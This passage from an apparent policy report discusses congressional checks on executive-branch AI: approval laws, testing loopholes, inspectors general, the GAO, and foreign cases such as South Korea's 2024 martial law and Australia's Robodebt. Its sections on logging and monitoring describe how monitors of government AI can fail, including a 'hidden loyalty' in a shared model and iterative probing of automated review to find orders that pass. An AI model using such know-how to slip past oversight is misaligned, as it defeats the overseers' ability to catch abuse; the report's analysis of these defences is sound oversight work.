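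| Mechanism | What happens if Congress does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required report | The system runs | Congress may only learn about it |
| Report and wait | The system runs after a delay, such as 45 days | Stopping it still takes a new law |
| Fast-track disapproval | The system runs | The president can veto the disapproval |
| Fast-track approval after a ban | The system stays off | Congress may block or neglect useful systems |
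| Sunset clause | The system's authority ends on a set date | The executive has a free hand until then |
| Lawsuit by Congress | The system runs | Congress must prove its own injury, and the case takes time |
| Legislative veto | The system runs | Courts will not enforce the veto |

Among the options that do not include a ban, a waiting period would be the most useful. Members of Congress could question officials, hire experts and publicize their objections before the system affected anyone. Covert-action law gives only a few committees similar advance notice. The Supreme Court has approved of fixed waiting periods but has never decided whether Congress may lengthen one by taking further action of its own.

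Fast-track disapproval has worked mostly when a new president was glad to see Congress cancel the previous president's rules. It would do much less to stop a sitting president from deploying a system he wanted.

Congress has kept writing legislative vetoes even though courts will not enforce them. One survey cited by the Congressional Research Service counted nearly 1,000 more between the *Chadha* decision and the end of 2013. Agencies sometimes comply because the committee they would defy controls next year's budget. Relying on such compliance for AI would be a mistake because courts usually strike out the veto and leave the rest of the statute in force, so a law that approved an AI system "subject to committee consent" could become an unconditional approval. Congress could avoid this by stating that the approval also falls if a court strikes out the condition.

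### Gridlock and emergencies

O'Keefe accepts that Congress is unpopular and often deadlocked, but answers that it has made detailed decisions of this kind before. Early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations, and Congress still takes a close interest in major weapons purchases.

A warship can stay in service for decades, though, while AI companies replace their models every few months. If each replacement needed a new law, agencies would often use models far behind those available to criminals. O'Keefe would let Congress approve some kinds of changes in advance, such as better security and user interfaces. Changing the underlying model is harder to classify because it could alter the system's behavior everywhere. Notice and a waiting period would be reasonable for a new model doing the same job, but any new job should require a new law.

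Congress could also guarantee a prompt vote by adopting fast-track rules, which can force a bill out of committee and limit debate in the Senate. These rules often restrict amendments too, so O'Keefe's negotiations would have to finish before the president formally applied. Decisions would be faster, but the minority would lose some protection because 41 senators could no longer block an approval.

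O'Keefe proposes no emergency exception. Few emergencies require an AI prosecutor within days, but a government might urgently need AI to trace the people behind a terrorist attack. If Congress adds an exception, the emergency authority should expire after a few weeks unless both houses vote to extend it. Otherwise, a lasting cyber threat could keep it in force indefinitely.

### A Congress loyal to the president

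The requirement would do little to stop a president whose party controlled both houses and did as he asked. It could even strengthen his position. Under Justice Jackson's framework, a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval, so a court would find it harder to stop an approved system than one the president had introduced alone.

In their research agenda on AI in the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues treat congressional approval of individual systems as an open question, and acknowledge that party loyalty often matters more to members than defending the powers of Congress. But even a loyal majority would have to describe the system in a bill and vote for it in public, and a few members with doubts or close elections coming might demand conditions. Expiry dates would help more. If each approval lasted two years, every new Congress would decide whether to continue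 it, and an opposition that had won only one house could let it lapse.

The ban would be most effective under divided government, which begins in January 2027, if President Trump agreed to sign it.

### Claims about command and law enforcement

Presidents often claim that the Constitution gives them control over how to deploy law enforcement officers. In a 2005 spending act, Congress told the border agency to move its checkpoints near Tucson at least once every seven days. Bush (2005), in *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2006*, replied that such decisions were part of the executive power and that he would treat the requirement as advice. A future president could say the same about a law limiting which AI systems investigators may use, and would also cite the commander-in-chief power if the system were military.

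A president's objection to the approval requirement is strongest for operations on a foreign battlefield, where the president might argue that Congress was choosing the army's tactics. O'Keefe avoids most of that dispute by suggesting the requirement only for domestic military deployments. The Constitution lets Congress raise armies and make rules for governing them, and the Posse Comitatus Act has restricted the domestic use of troops for well over a century. Congress would also have a stronger legal case for regulating which tools the government may buy and operate than for deciding whom the government should investigate. For example, an approval law that told prosecutors which suspects to charge first would invite an unnecessary legal challenge.

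### Calling a deployment a test

Agencies need an exemption for testing, because they must test an AI system before they can show Congress how it performs. An agency could abuse this exemption by running a "pilot" on real people for years. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent that, but two programs from the years after the September 11 attacks suggest that the drafting would have to be very careful.

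The first was CAPPS II, a plan to check airline passengers against government and private databases and give each one a risk level. ACLU's *Legislation mandating GAO report on CAPPS II* (2004) reproduces the condition Congress put on the program's funding. The agency could not deploy the system "on other than a test basis" until the GAO reported that the system met eight requirements, including a way for passengers to appeal and safeguards against abuse. The agency also could not use information from the tests to screen anyone.

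The Bush administration said it would treat the GAO's report as advisory. *GAO Slams CAPPS II* (2004), a legal blog post, argued that a court would probably agree, because after *Chadha* an agency that works for Congress cannot control how the executive carries out a law. The report still had an effect. The GAO reviewed CAPPS II in February 2004, and the Department of Homeland Security canceled it that August, partly over privacy.

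Its replacement, Secure Flight, showed how intrusive a test can be. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) reports that a contractor sent data brokers about 240,000 names, consisting of 43,000 from passenger records and variations on them. The brokers sent back more than 100 million records, many of them about people who had not flown in the month under study. The agency had told the public that it would not store commercial data, but it and its contractors did. Route Fifty's *DHS* (2006) reported that the department's own privacy office also found that the test did not match its public description. Officials said they had not used the data to make decisions about real passengers, and the GAO found no sign that they had. The rule against using test data for screening therefore seems to have held, but it did not limit how much data the agency could collect.

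A testing exemption for AI should address both problems. Agencies could use invented or old records where possible, report the size of each test in advance, and delete the results afterward. Congress could also forbid them from passing test results to investigators. A test that needed live data on millions of people would then require approval like any other deployment.

Parts of the second program, Total Information Awareness, survived under other names. In 2003, Congress closed the Pentagon office that ran it, but officials told the Associated Press that some of its projects had moved to intelligence offices (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*). Salon (2006), citing the National Journal, reported that the main prototype had become "Basketball" and another project "Topsail". A contractor's employee had reminded colleagues to refer to the original program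 as terminated.

Some legislators helped officials preserve the program while the public saw Congress end it. Schneier on Security's *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* quotes an article reporting that the spending law that closed the office had a classified annex that kept money for the program's components if other agencies took them over. The annex limited their use to military or foreign intelligence purposes. O'Keefe's ban should therefore require every approval to appear in a public law, even if some technical details stay in a secret annex.

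Congress had learned to draft more carefully by 2005, when its condition on passenger screening covered CAPPS II, Secure Flight "or any successor system", as the Congressional Research Service notes. An AI ban should go further and name the function, such as choosing people for investigation, so that officials couldn't avoid the ban by renaming a system or moving it to another agency. It should also cover groups of narrow tools that together perform that function. Facial recognition, a location database and a program that ranks suspects might each qualify for O'Keefe's exemption, but officials could combine them into something very close to the system in his example.

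### Technical staff for Congress

Few members of Congress could tell from an application whether such a system had been tested well. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office to advise them. It would have a permanent group of technical experts, some with security clearances, and secure computers on which members of Congress could try prototypes. The staff would run some tests themselves and check the quality of tests run by the executive branch and outside groups. O'Keefe does not want Congress to rely on the executive branch's own testing center for this, because that branch is the one asking for approval.

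Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recounts that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it nonpartisan analysis of scientific questions, and stopped funding it in 1995. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office, but a new Republican majority was looking for cuts, and some members thought its reports were too slow or duplicated work done elsewhere. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to revive it, citing AI as one reason.

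O'Keefe would organize his office differently, with separate majority and minority staffs and a smaller nonpartisan group. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Each party would then have experts it trusted and a reason to preserve the office. But members could receive two conflicting reports on the same system and believe whichever came from their own side. The nonpartisan group should therefore run the basic tests and publish one set of results, leaving the party staffs to argue about what Congress should do.

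The office could only advise, not certify a system or suspend its approval, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The office would be useful even without the ban, because committees already have to judge what agencies tell them about AI. The new House majority could start in January 2027 by using existing House funds to hire a few technical specialists for its committees, which would not require the president's signature.

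## Inspectors general, auditors and automatic records

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. According to the Associated Press, they included all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general, and each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". A president may fire inspectors general, but federal law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Government Executive, 2025), and Trump gave neither the notice nor the reasons.

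Eight of the inspectors general Trump fired sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them while the case continued. She wrote that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Even if she had reinstated them, Trump could have given the required 30 days' notice and then lawfully removed them, as Spector explained for Reuters.

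That reasoning makes sense for the plaintiffs, who could claim only their own injuries. But Congress lost more than they did, because it could have used the month of notice to ask what each inspector general was investigating and to secure unfinished work. A president who skips the notice gets an immediate vacancy and, under this precedent, may face no penalty.

The offices could still investigate after the dismissals. In spring 2025 the Republican chairman and top Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's acting inspector general to examine Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a private messaging app, to discuss strikes in Yemen. The office reported in December that he had broken department rules. But Hegseth declined an interview, and officials had let the app automatically delete messages that investigators couldn't recover, so they had to rely partly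 on copies that The Atlantic had published.

### Overseers whom the president can fire

In 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to protect overseers inside the executive branch from being fired. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed her removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, the Supreme Court (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld this kind of protection, and held that the president must be able to remove officials like Slaughter at will. The reasoning covers officials who exercise executive power, which includes writing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing on the government's behalf.

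The president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

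The Court did not decide whether "inferior officers", who work under officials the president appoints, keep their protections against removal. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, report that the first district judge to consider the question upheld those protections. Inspectors general work under the general supervision of an agency head, so they might benefit if courts treat them as inferior officers. But the president nominates the inspectors general in cabinet departments, and his lawyers could now argue that even a 30-day wait before removal unconstitutionally keeps an official in place against the president's will.

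A board with the power to license frontier models, or to block training runs at a government lab, would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could fire any member who voted no. Congress can still regulate how such a board makes decisions, and the Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes. Suppose a statute banned a system until four of a board's five members approved it. If the president fired two objectors, the board could approve nothing until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement, so the system would stay off. This works only if the system is off to begin with, because a board that needed four votes to stop a system already in use could not stop it after the same two firings.

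### A watchdog that works for Congress

The GAO is in a stronger position because it belongs to the legislative branch. The Supreme Court wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and it distinguished powers to investigate and inform from the power to enforce the law. The president appoints the head of the GAO, the comptroller general, to a 15-year term but cannot fire him. Congress can remove him by impeachment or, for listed causes, by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

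The GAO's power to sue is less secure. The comptroller general can sue for records and can also sue when the executive withholds money that Congress appropriated. The *Slaughter* opinion puts the discretionary power to seek relief in court at "the very core of executive authority", which gives an agency's lawyers a new reason to call such a suit unconstitutional. *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the first Trump administration repeatedly refused the GAO's requests, and that a conservative legal group was suing to have the GAO declared part of the executive. *Insulating Legislative Agencies* (NYU Law Democracy Project, 2026) calls the GAO a "boundary" institution for similar reasons.

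A president who can choose a friendly comptroller general may not need to win that argument. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, leaving the office under an acting head. By law, a bipartisan commission of members of Congress recommends at least three candidates. Heckman (2026), in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, reports that the last search took more than a year, but in November 2026 members got 24 hours to find names. Trump then nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. The budget office has fought the GAO since Trump's first term, as Krawzak (2026) notes in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*. In September, the GAO had found that the administration illegally canceled $810 million in spending.

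Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*, 2026). Senator John Curtis, a Republican who had worried that the choice was too partisan, accepted his promise of independence (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*, 2026). A Senate committee advanced Ueland's nomination 8 to 7 on party lines (Litman, 2026). At the start of December, the full Senate was expected to vote before the end of the year (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026).

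If the Senate confirms Ueland, he could serve until late 2041. The new Democratic majorities would depend on him for audits of the administration he had just left. The president who chose him could not fire him for unwelcome findings, a protection no inspector general has.

### What auditors have found about government AI

The GAO reported in July 2025 that eleven agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. The agencies compiled these inventories themselves, and in a December 2023 audit the GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries from 15 of the 20 agencies that reported uses. The Pentagon does not have to list individual uses, and intelligence agencies do not have to list any, so the inventories leave out the systems most relevant to a coup or to spying on opponents. Auditors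 also can't learn much from the inventories about what officials ask a system to do, because the entries describe its purpose.

Within days of the firings, the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, one of two cabinet-department inspectors general who kept their jobs, published an audit of the department's AI. The department had issued guidance and appointed a chief AI officer, but the auditors concluded that it needed to do more to protect privacy and civil rights and to track where it used AI. The audit is useful as criticism of management, but a committee could not learn from it whether somebody had used one of the tools against a political rival.

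Evidence may also be gone before auditors arrive. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told a House committee in June 2025 that Department of Government Efficiency staff had copied agencies' data partly to train AI systems, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Gives Lawmakers a Tour Through DOGE-Driven AI Risks*. In his written testimony, which Lambert reposted as *Written Expert Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, he said there was "almost no way to do an audit" of what they had copied or who had it.

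Secrecy further limits what inspectors general and auditors can see. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing a sensitive operation if this is necessary to protect national security, and the CIA director has a similar power. Both must explain their decision to Congress, so at least a few members learn that an audit was blocked. The GAO has staff with security clearances and audits many classified weapons programs, but a 2011 intelligence directive generally reserves information about covert action and intelligence sources for the intelligence committees. The Pentagon may brief only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee on its most secret programs. If one of those programs used AI to watch Americans, the GAO might never learn enough to request its records.

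### Following one request from log to committee

AI systems could make some oversight easier because they can record everything they do. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy without approval from the National Archives. Software would flag suspicious actions to a congressional committee or to a court like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest AI that reports abuses to Congress, and ask whether it could send committees live updates and comply with subpoenas by itself.

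Suppose an official at an investigative agency asks an AI agent for the travel, bank and phone records of a reporter who has criticized the president. The official gives no case number, but the agent complies. The log records who asked, the exact words of the request, the version of the model, the databases the agent opened and the answer it gave. A monitoring program flags the entry because a search on a named person should have a case number. The next morning a cleared reviewer at the GAO reads it and asks the agency for the legal basis for the search. When the agency has not answered within five days, the reviewer sends the file to the chair and the senior minority member of a judiciary committee at the same time, so that neither can suppress it.

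The committee could then question the official and subpoena the supervisor. If the file was not classified, members could also tell the reporter, who could finally take evidence of an injury to court.

That entry is hard to find among all the others. If government AI takes ten million actions a day and ten of them are abuses, a monitor that catches 90 percent of abuses and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent actions would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 200 people working full time. A second program could reread the flagged entries in more detail. The table assumes that it keeps 90 percent of the real abuses and throws out 99 percent of the false alarms.

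| Stage | Real abuses | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | 9 | About 10,000 | About 210 |
| After the second monitor | About 8 | About 100 | 2 or 3 |

A small office could handle roughly 108 files a day, of which one in 13 would involve real abuse. But these figures hold only if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors built on the same model might miss the same kind of abuse, and a hidden loyalty in that model could make both fail at once.

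Some abuse also looks innocent when each log entry is read alone. If thousands of people were guilty of an offense and prosecutors charged only the president's critics, every file might still have a case number and a valid warrant. To detect the pattern, a monitor would have to compare those who were charged to those who were not. That would require statistical analysis of months of logs, and information about political views that many people would not want any government office to hold.

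Unlike a committee, a judge could respond to a flag by ordering an agency to stop. But an automatic stream of flags might not give a judge a dispute to rule on. Sending flags to the surveillance court would make most sense where officials already need the court's permission, because the judges could check whether the AI had stayed within their orders.

### Who holds the logs

An agency that keeps the only copy of its logs can delete them, and its head can raise the monitor's threshold until the monitor flags almost nothing. The AI supplier may not have a copy either, because government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, according to Forethought. Moving the monitor to an inspector general's office would make tampering harder for a mid-level official, but not for a president who could fire the inspector general.

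Congress could require the GAO to keep a second copy of the records, but that copy would be a very valuable target for foreign spies. A less risky safeguard is to send the GAO a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code computed from its contents. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about a secret operation, but if somebody later changed or removed the entry, the records would no longer match the fingerprints. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI could audit other AI without revealing sensitive information.

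Fingerprints can't detect an action that no system logged. Officials who know that the approved AI reports to Congress may use another one, as Hegseth and his colleagues used Signal. The law should therefore make logging a condition of operating the system, so that an agency that switched off the log could no longer lawfully use it. If anyone then found an unapproved tool, the tool itself would be evidence of wrongdoing.

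Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their aides need clearances, which the executive grants. A warning that only two members may read, without technical help, would often be useless. Congress could require that a fixed number of GAO staff hold clearances for every program that uses high-risk AI, and that agencies tell the committees immediately if they deny any of them access. The president could still raise plausible constitutional objections, since courts have long treated control over national security secrets as largely a presidential power.

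Executive privilege is the stronger objection to AI that answers subpoenas automatically. Courts decide whether Congress's need for a document outweighs a president's interest in keeping it confidential. A system that handed over files at once would give the president no chance to claim privilege, and judges would probably not allow it. Congress could ask for a more limited system that gathers and preserves every relevant record on the day a subpoena arrives, then releases the records after 14 days unless a named official has claimed privilege over particular documents in writing. The White House could then no longer defeat a subpoena by delay alone, because it would have to say what it was withholding.

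An AI that reported abuses on its own initiative would need especially narrow instructions, because it could mistake a lawful operation for abuse, or a foreign agent could trick it into sending secrets to the wrong place. It would be safer to let the AI contact only a cleared office, and only about a short list of acts such as deleting logs or searching for a person without a case number.

### Protecting the people who still work there

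Human whistleblowers can report things that no log contains, such as what a supervisor said in a corridor. Intelligence employees who want to report wrongdoing mainly go through an inspector general. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged it urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress within the seven days the law allowed, so Atkinson told the intelligence committees that it existed. They received the complaint about two weeks later. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

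An inspector general who feared dismissal might have said nothing, and the committees would not have known what to demand. Forethought wants Congress to let national security whistleblowers speak directly to lawmakers. According to Government Executive, two House Democrats introduced a bill in November 2026 to block an administration plan for a nondisclosure agreement covering the federal workforce.

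Complete logs could make it easier to catch employees who report illegal programs. A log of every search would show which analyst looked for proof of such a program the week before a committee heard about it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest AI tools that would let employees send information to overseers anonymously and without a trace, which conflicts with logging everything. Congress should probably exempt the reporting channel from the log and bar agencies from using the rest of the log to look for sources. Officials might break that rule, but a court could then treat searching the log for a source as retaliation in itself.

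### A successor who learns the rules

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* describes a risk that remains even when logs and monitors work as intended. Once a president inherits an automated review, his aides can draft an order, see whether the system passes or flags it, reword it and try again. This lets them search the gray area of the law for harmful actions that the review will accept, without openly breaking a rule.

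The paper's model gives the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of producing an order that passes and does real damage, and such an order has a 1 in 10 chance of lasting long enough to matter. Each attempt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If aides can try 20 versions in each of 50 offices, they have 1,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

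By the same formula, limiting officials to five versions per office would lower the chance from 63 to about 22 percent. If courts or committees reversed bad orders quickly enough to halve the chance that one lasted, the overall chance would fall to about 39 percent. The paper also recommends separating the people who test an action from those who carry it out, so that an action that passes does not immediately become a usable order.

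In this model, records that overseers can read deter open abuse, but uniform rules across many agencies help insiders reuse whatever trick worked in one of them. Reforms usually introduce both, and the early gains from better records may be large enough to hide the later harm from uniform rules.

The argument rests on assumptions and has no supporting data yet. According to the paper, the danger shrinks if clearer rules remove the gray area quickly enough. The argument also treats attempts as independent, but a reviewer who saw 20 versions of the same strange order might well become suspicious, which is a reason to log the drafts as well as the final order. Secret criteria would be harder to learn, but they would also be unfair to honest officials and hard for Congress to check. Overseers could instead publish the rules and keep the timing of human checks unpredictable, with GAO staff reading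 a random sample of approved actions each week. A president's aides could still test drafts on the program as often as it allows, but they couldn't find out in advance which approved orders a person would read.

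## Legislative checks in South Korea, Australia and Britain

Three other democracies have tested some of these checks on governments that used little or no AI. South Korea's legislature stopped a president who tried to rule by martial law. Australia took more than four years to end a crude automated debt program. In Britain, a committee with access to secrets has struggled to stay independent of the government it oversees.

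### Martial law in Seoul

In late 2024, opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in South Korea's National Assembly. They had impeached several of President Yoon Suk Yeol's officials and were cutting his budget. On the night of December 3, Yoon declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

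South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law on his own, but he must lift it if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. The opposition therefore needed 151 members in the chamber.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| About 10:50 | Police close the Assembly's gates |
| About 11:06 | Police start letting members and staff in |
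| 11:37 | Police close the gates again |
| About 11:50 | The first special forces helicopters land |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 1:01 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| About 4:30 | The cabinet lifts it |

Some members came through the gates while they were open, and others climbed the fence, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, filmed himself climbing it and asked citizens to come and help. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Eighteen of the 190 members who voted belonged to Yoon's party.

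Removing Yoon took longer. Impeachment needs 200 votes, and on December 7 only 195 members took part because most of his party boycotted the vote. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, which suspended him from office. Presidential guards blocked investigators' first attempt to arrest him, but a second attempt succeeded on January 15. The Constitutional Court voted eight to none to remove him in April 2025, and Lee won the election that followed.

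The Assembly had also passed bills to appoint an independent prosecutor, but an acting president vetoed them twice, and the prosecutor took over only after Lee's election. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. The court found that he had sent troops to paralyze parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Yoon maintains he only wanted to warn the opposition. The appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, as the journalist Yoon Min-sik reported in *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (2026).

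Two other cases show which checks had failed before that night. The law required Yoon to consult his cabinet. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, Associated Press, 2026) reports that he called 11 members to his office, where several say he only informed them of his decision, and that he called nine others too late or not at all. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for this and related offenses, including falsifying the martial law proclamation.

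The other case concerns drones that the military secretly flew over Pyongyang around October 2024. Prosecutors said Yoon wanted to provoke North Korea and use its reaction to justify martial law. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The Assembly could end martial law in a few hours because Yoon had to announce it, but it had no comparable chance to stop the drone flights because they were secret.

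### Orders that people did not carry out

Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak thought this was illegal, and his soldiers never forced their way into the chamber. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he received a similar order and told his reinforcements not to cross a bridge over the Han River.

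Officers controlling the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the flights. Without that delay, the soldiers could have landed at about the time police first opened the gates.

Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that the chief of military counterintelligence gave him a list of people to arrest and asked for help tracing them. Hong did not help. Counterintelligence officers sent to seize the election commission's servers also dawdled on the way, after their own lawyers objected.

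The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Forethought thinks the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The witnesses' accounts call for some caution, since several of them faced prosecution or disgrace and had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant. Hundreds of soldiers boarded the helicopters, and the police closed the gates twice. But investigators could check the troops' movements and the helicopters' arrival times against other records, which support the claim that people slowed the operation.

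### If machines had done the work

The rest of this comparison is inference, because Yoon's forces are not known to have used AI for any of these tasks. It takes the theory that AI removes human refusal and applies it to the events of one night.

| What helped the Assembly | How automation could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Officials did not trace the people on the arrest list | Software could locate every member from phone, camera and license plate records |
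| Police opened the gates for half an hour, and members found unguarded stretches of fence | Drones and sensors could watch the whole perimeter |
| Airspace controllers asked what the flights were for | A system could clear any flight that carried the right code |
| Soldiers avoided hurting members and staff | Machines would press on unless their designers had made them refuse |
| Commanders accepted the vote and withdrew | Forces loyal only to the president could stay |

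Surveillance is probably the most important of these. The arrest list had about 14 names, so arresting everyone on it would not have prevented the vote. Yoon needed to keep out 40 of the 190 members, which would have left 150, one short of a majority. Finding and stopping 40 politicians across Seoul in two and a half hours would have taken many well-informed officers, any of whom could have warned the others. A handful of operators could use software to find them, and this needs much less advanced AI than a robot army. Police would still have to make the arrests, but each officer might know about only one.

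Automation would not have helped Yoon in every way. His attempt failed partly because he planned it poorly, telling few people in advance and sending in badly briefed troops. An automated force would have needed contracts, engineers and several annual budgets, and the Assembly would have had to approve those budgets. Its members might have discovered the danger years earlier if they had asked whom the machines would obey. If they had not asked, they would have had much less chance of stopping the machines on the night Yoon declared martial law.

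In July 2025 South Korea's National Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to forbid obstructing its members and to bar soldiers and police from its grounds without the speaker's permission. Automated forces would need this rule built in. Forethought suggests geofencing, or software limits on where a weapon can operate. A geofence around the Assembly would be useful only if the president could not switch it off alone, so switching it off should require a key held by the speaker's office.

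The Assembly could also let members vote remotely when troops block the building. That would make arrests less effective, but a government that controlled the phone networks could cut members off or dispute who had voted. Remote voting should therefore be a backup to meeting in person.

### Australia's unlawful debts

Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme is relevant because it lasted for more than four years even though hundreds of thousands of people could see what the government was doing to them. It was not a power grab, since ministers wanted to save money on welfare and nobody used the scheme to stay in office. It also did not involve AI in the modern sense.

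The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. A computer compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match, the agency often divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

Suppose someone claimed benefits while unemployed for 13 fortnights, then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Their annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. The agency would conclude that they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment without reporting it, and would demand some of the benefits back. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. At its height, the automated system started about 20,000 such cases a week, about as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

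The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from about 381,000. It agreed in 2020 to refund the money, settled a lawsuit for a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

| Who examined it | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal, from March 2017 | One member, Terry Carney, ruled that averages could not prove a debt | The agency did not appeal and carried on |
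| Commonwealth Ombudsman, April 2017 | The letters and website were confusing and unfair to recipients | The agency improved them and kept averaging |
| Senate committee, June 2017 | The government should suspend the scheme | The government refused |
| Federal Court, November 2019 | The debt claimed from one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid | The government had given up relying on averages alone a few days earlier |
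| Federal Court, June 2021 | The scheme was a "massive failure of public administration" | The court approved the settlement |
| Royal Commission, July 2023 | The scheme was "neither fair nor legal" | The government accepted its recommendations, some only in principle |

### Why the warnings failed

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the social services department correctly advised that averaging was unlawful unless Parliament changed the law. The proposal that went to cabinet left out this advice. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, allowed cabinet to be misled. He denies this.

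The ombudsman could demand documents but relied on officials who misled his office about the legal advice. His report therefore covered how the agency communicated, not whether the debts were lawful. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. A weak audit can be worse than none if it lets a government claim to have been independently checked.

Carney's rulings should have ended the practice, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The agency did not appeal, so it avoided a public judgment that would have applied to everyone. When another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency cancelled her debt, which left the judge with little to decide. Amato's case led to a ruling because her lawyers continued it after the agency refunded her money.

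Australian senators could question officials in public, and the opposition often had enough votes to start an inquiry in the Senate, where the government lacked a majority. But the government refused to show them its legal advice, claiming public interest immunity, which is roughly equivalent to executive privilege in the United States. The Senate can in theory punish ministers for such refusals but rarely does more than censure them.

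In early 2017, after recipients criticized the scheme in the press, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had his office use information about recipients in the media. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power because it was meant to discourage criticism, which Tudge disputes. A government with detailed records on everyone it pays can intimidate critics without sophisticated technology.

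The Royal Commission began only after voters replaced the government in 2022. The new ministers had good reason to open their predecessors' files, but they rejected the commission's suggestion to remove the special protection for cabinet documents in Australia's freedom of information law. Removing it would have exposed their own files too.

An AI system that secretly ranked people for investigation would probably take longer to expose than Robodebt, because the people it singled out would not be notified. Robodebt's victims each got a letter stating how much they supposedly owed, and they could find the mistake by checking the amount against their payslips. Two of the remedies would carry over to AI. Agencies could be required to publish the legal basis for an automated system before using it, and, if a tribunal ruled against the system, to appeal within a fixed time or stop using it.

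### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee is the only body in Britain's Parliament with regular access to secret intelligence. It has nine members, drawn from both houses. According to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025), the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, the two houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. The committee oversees the domestic intelligence service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the signals agency GCHQ, and several intelligence units in government departments.

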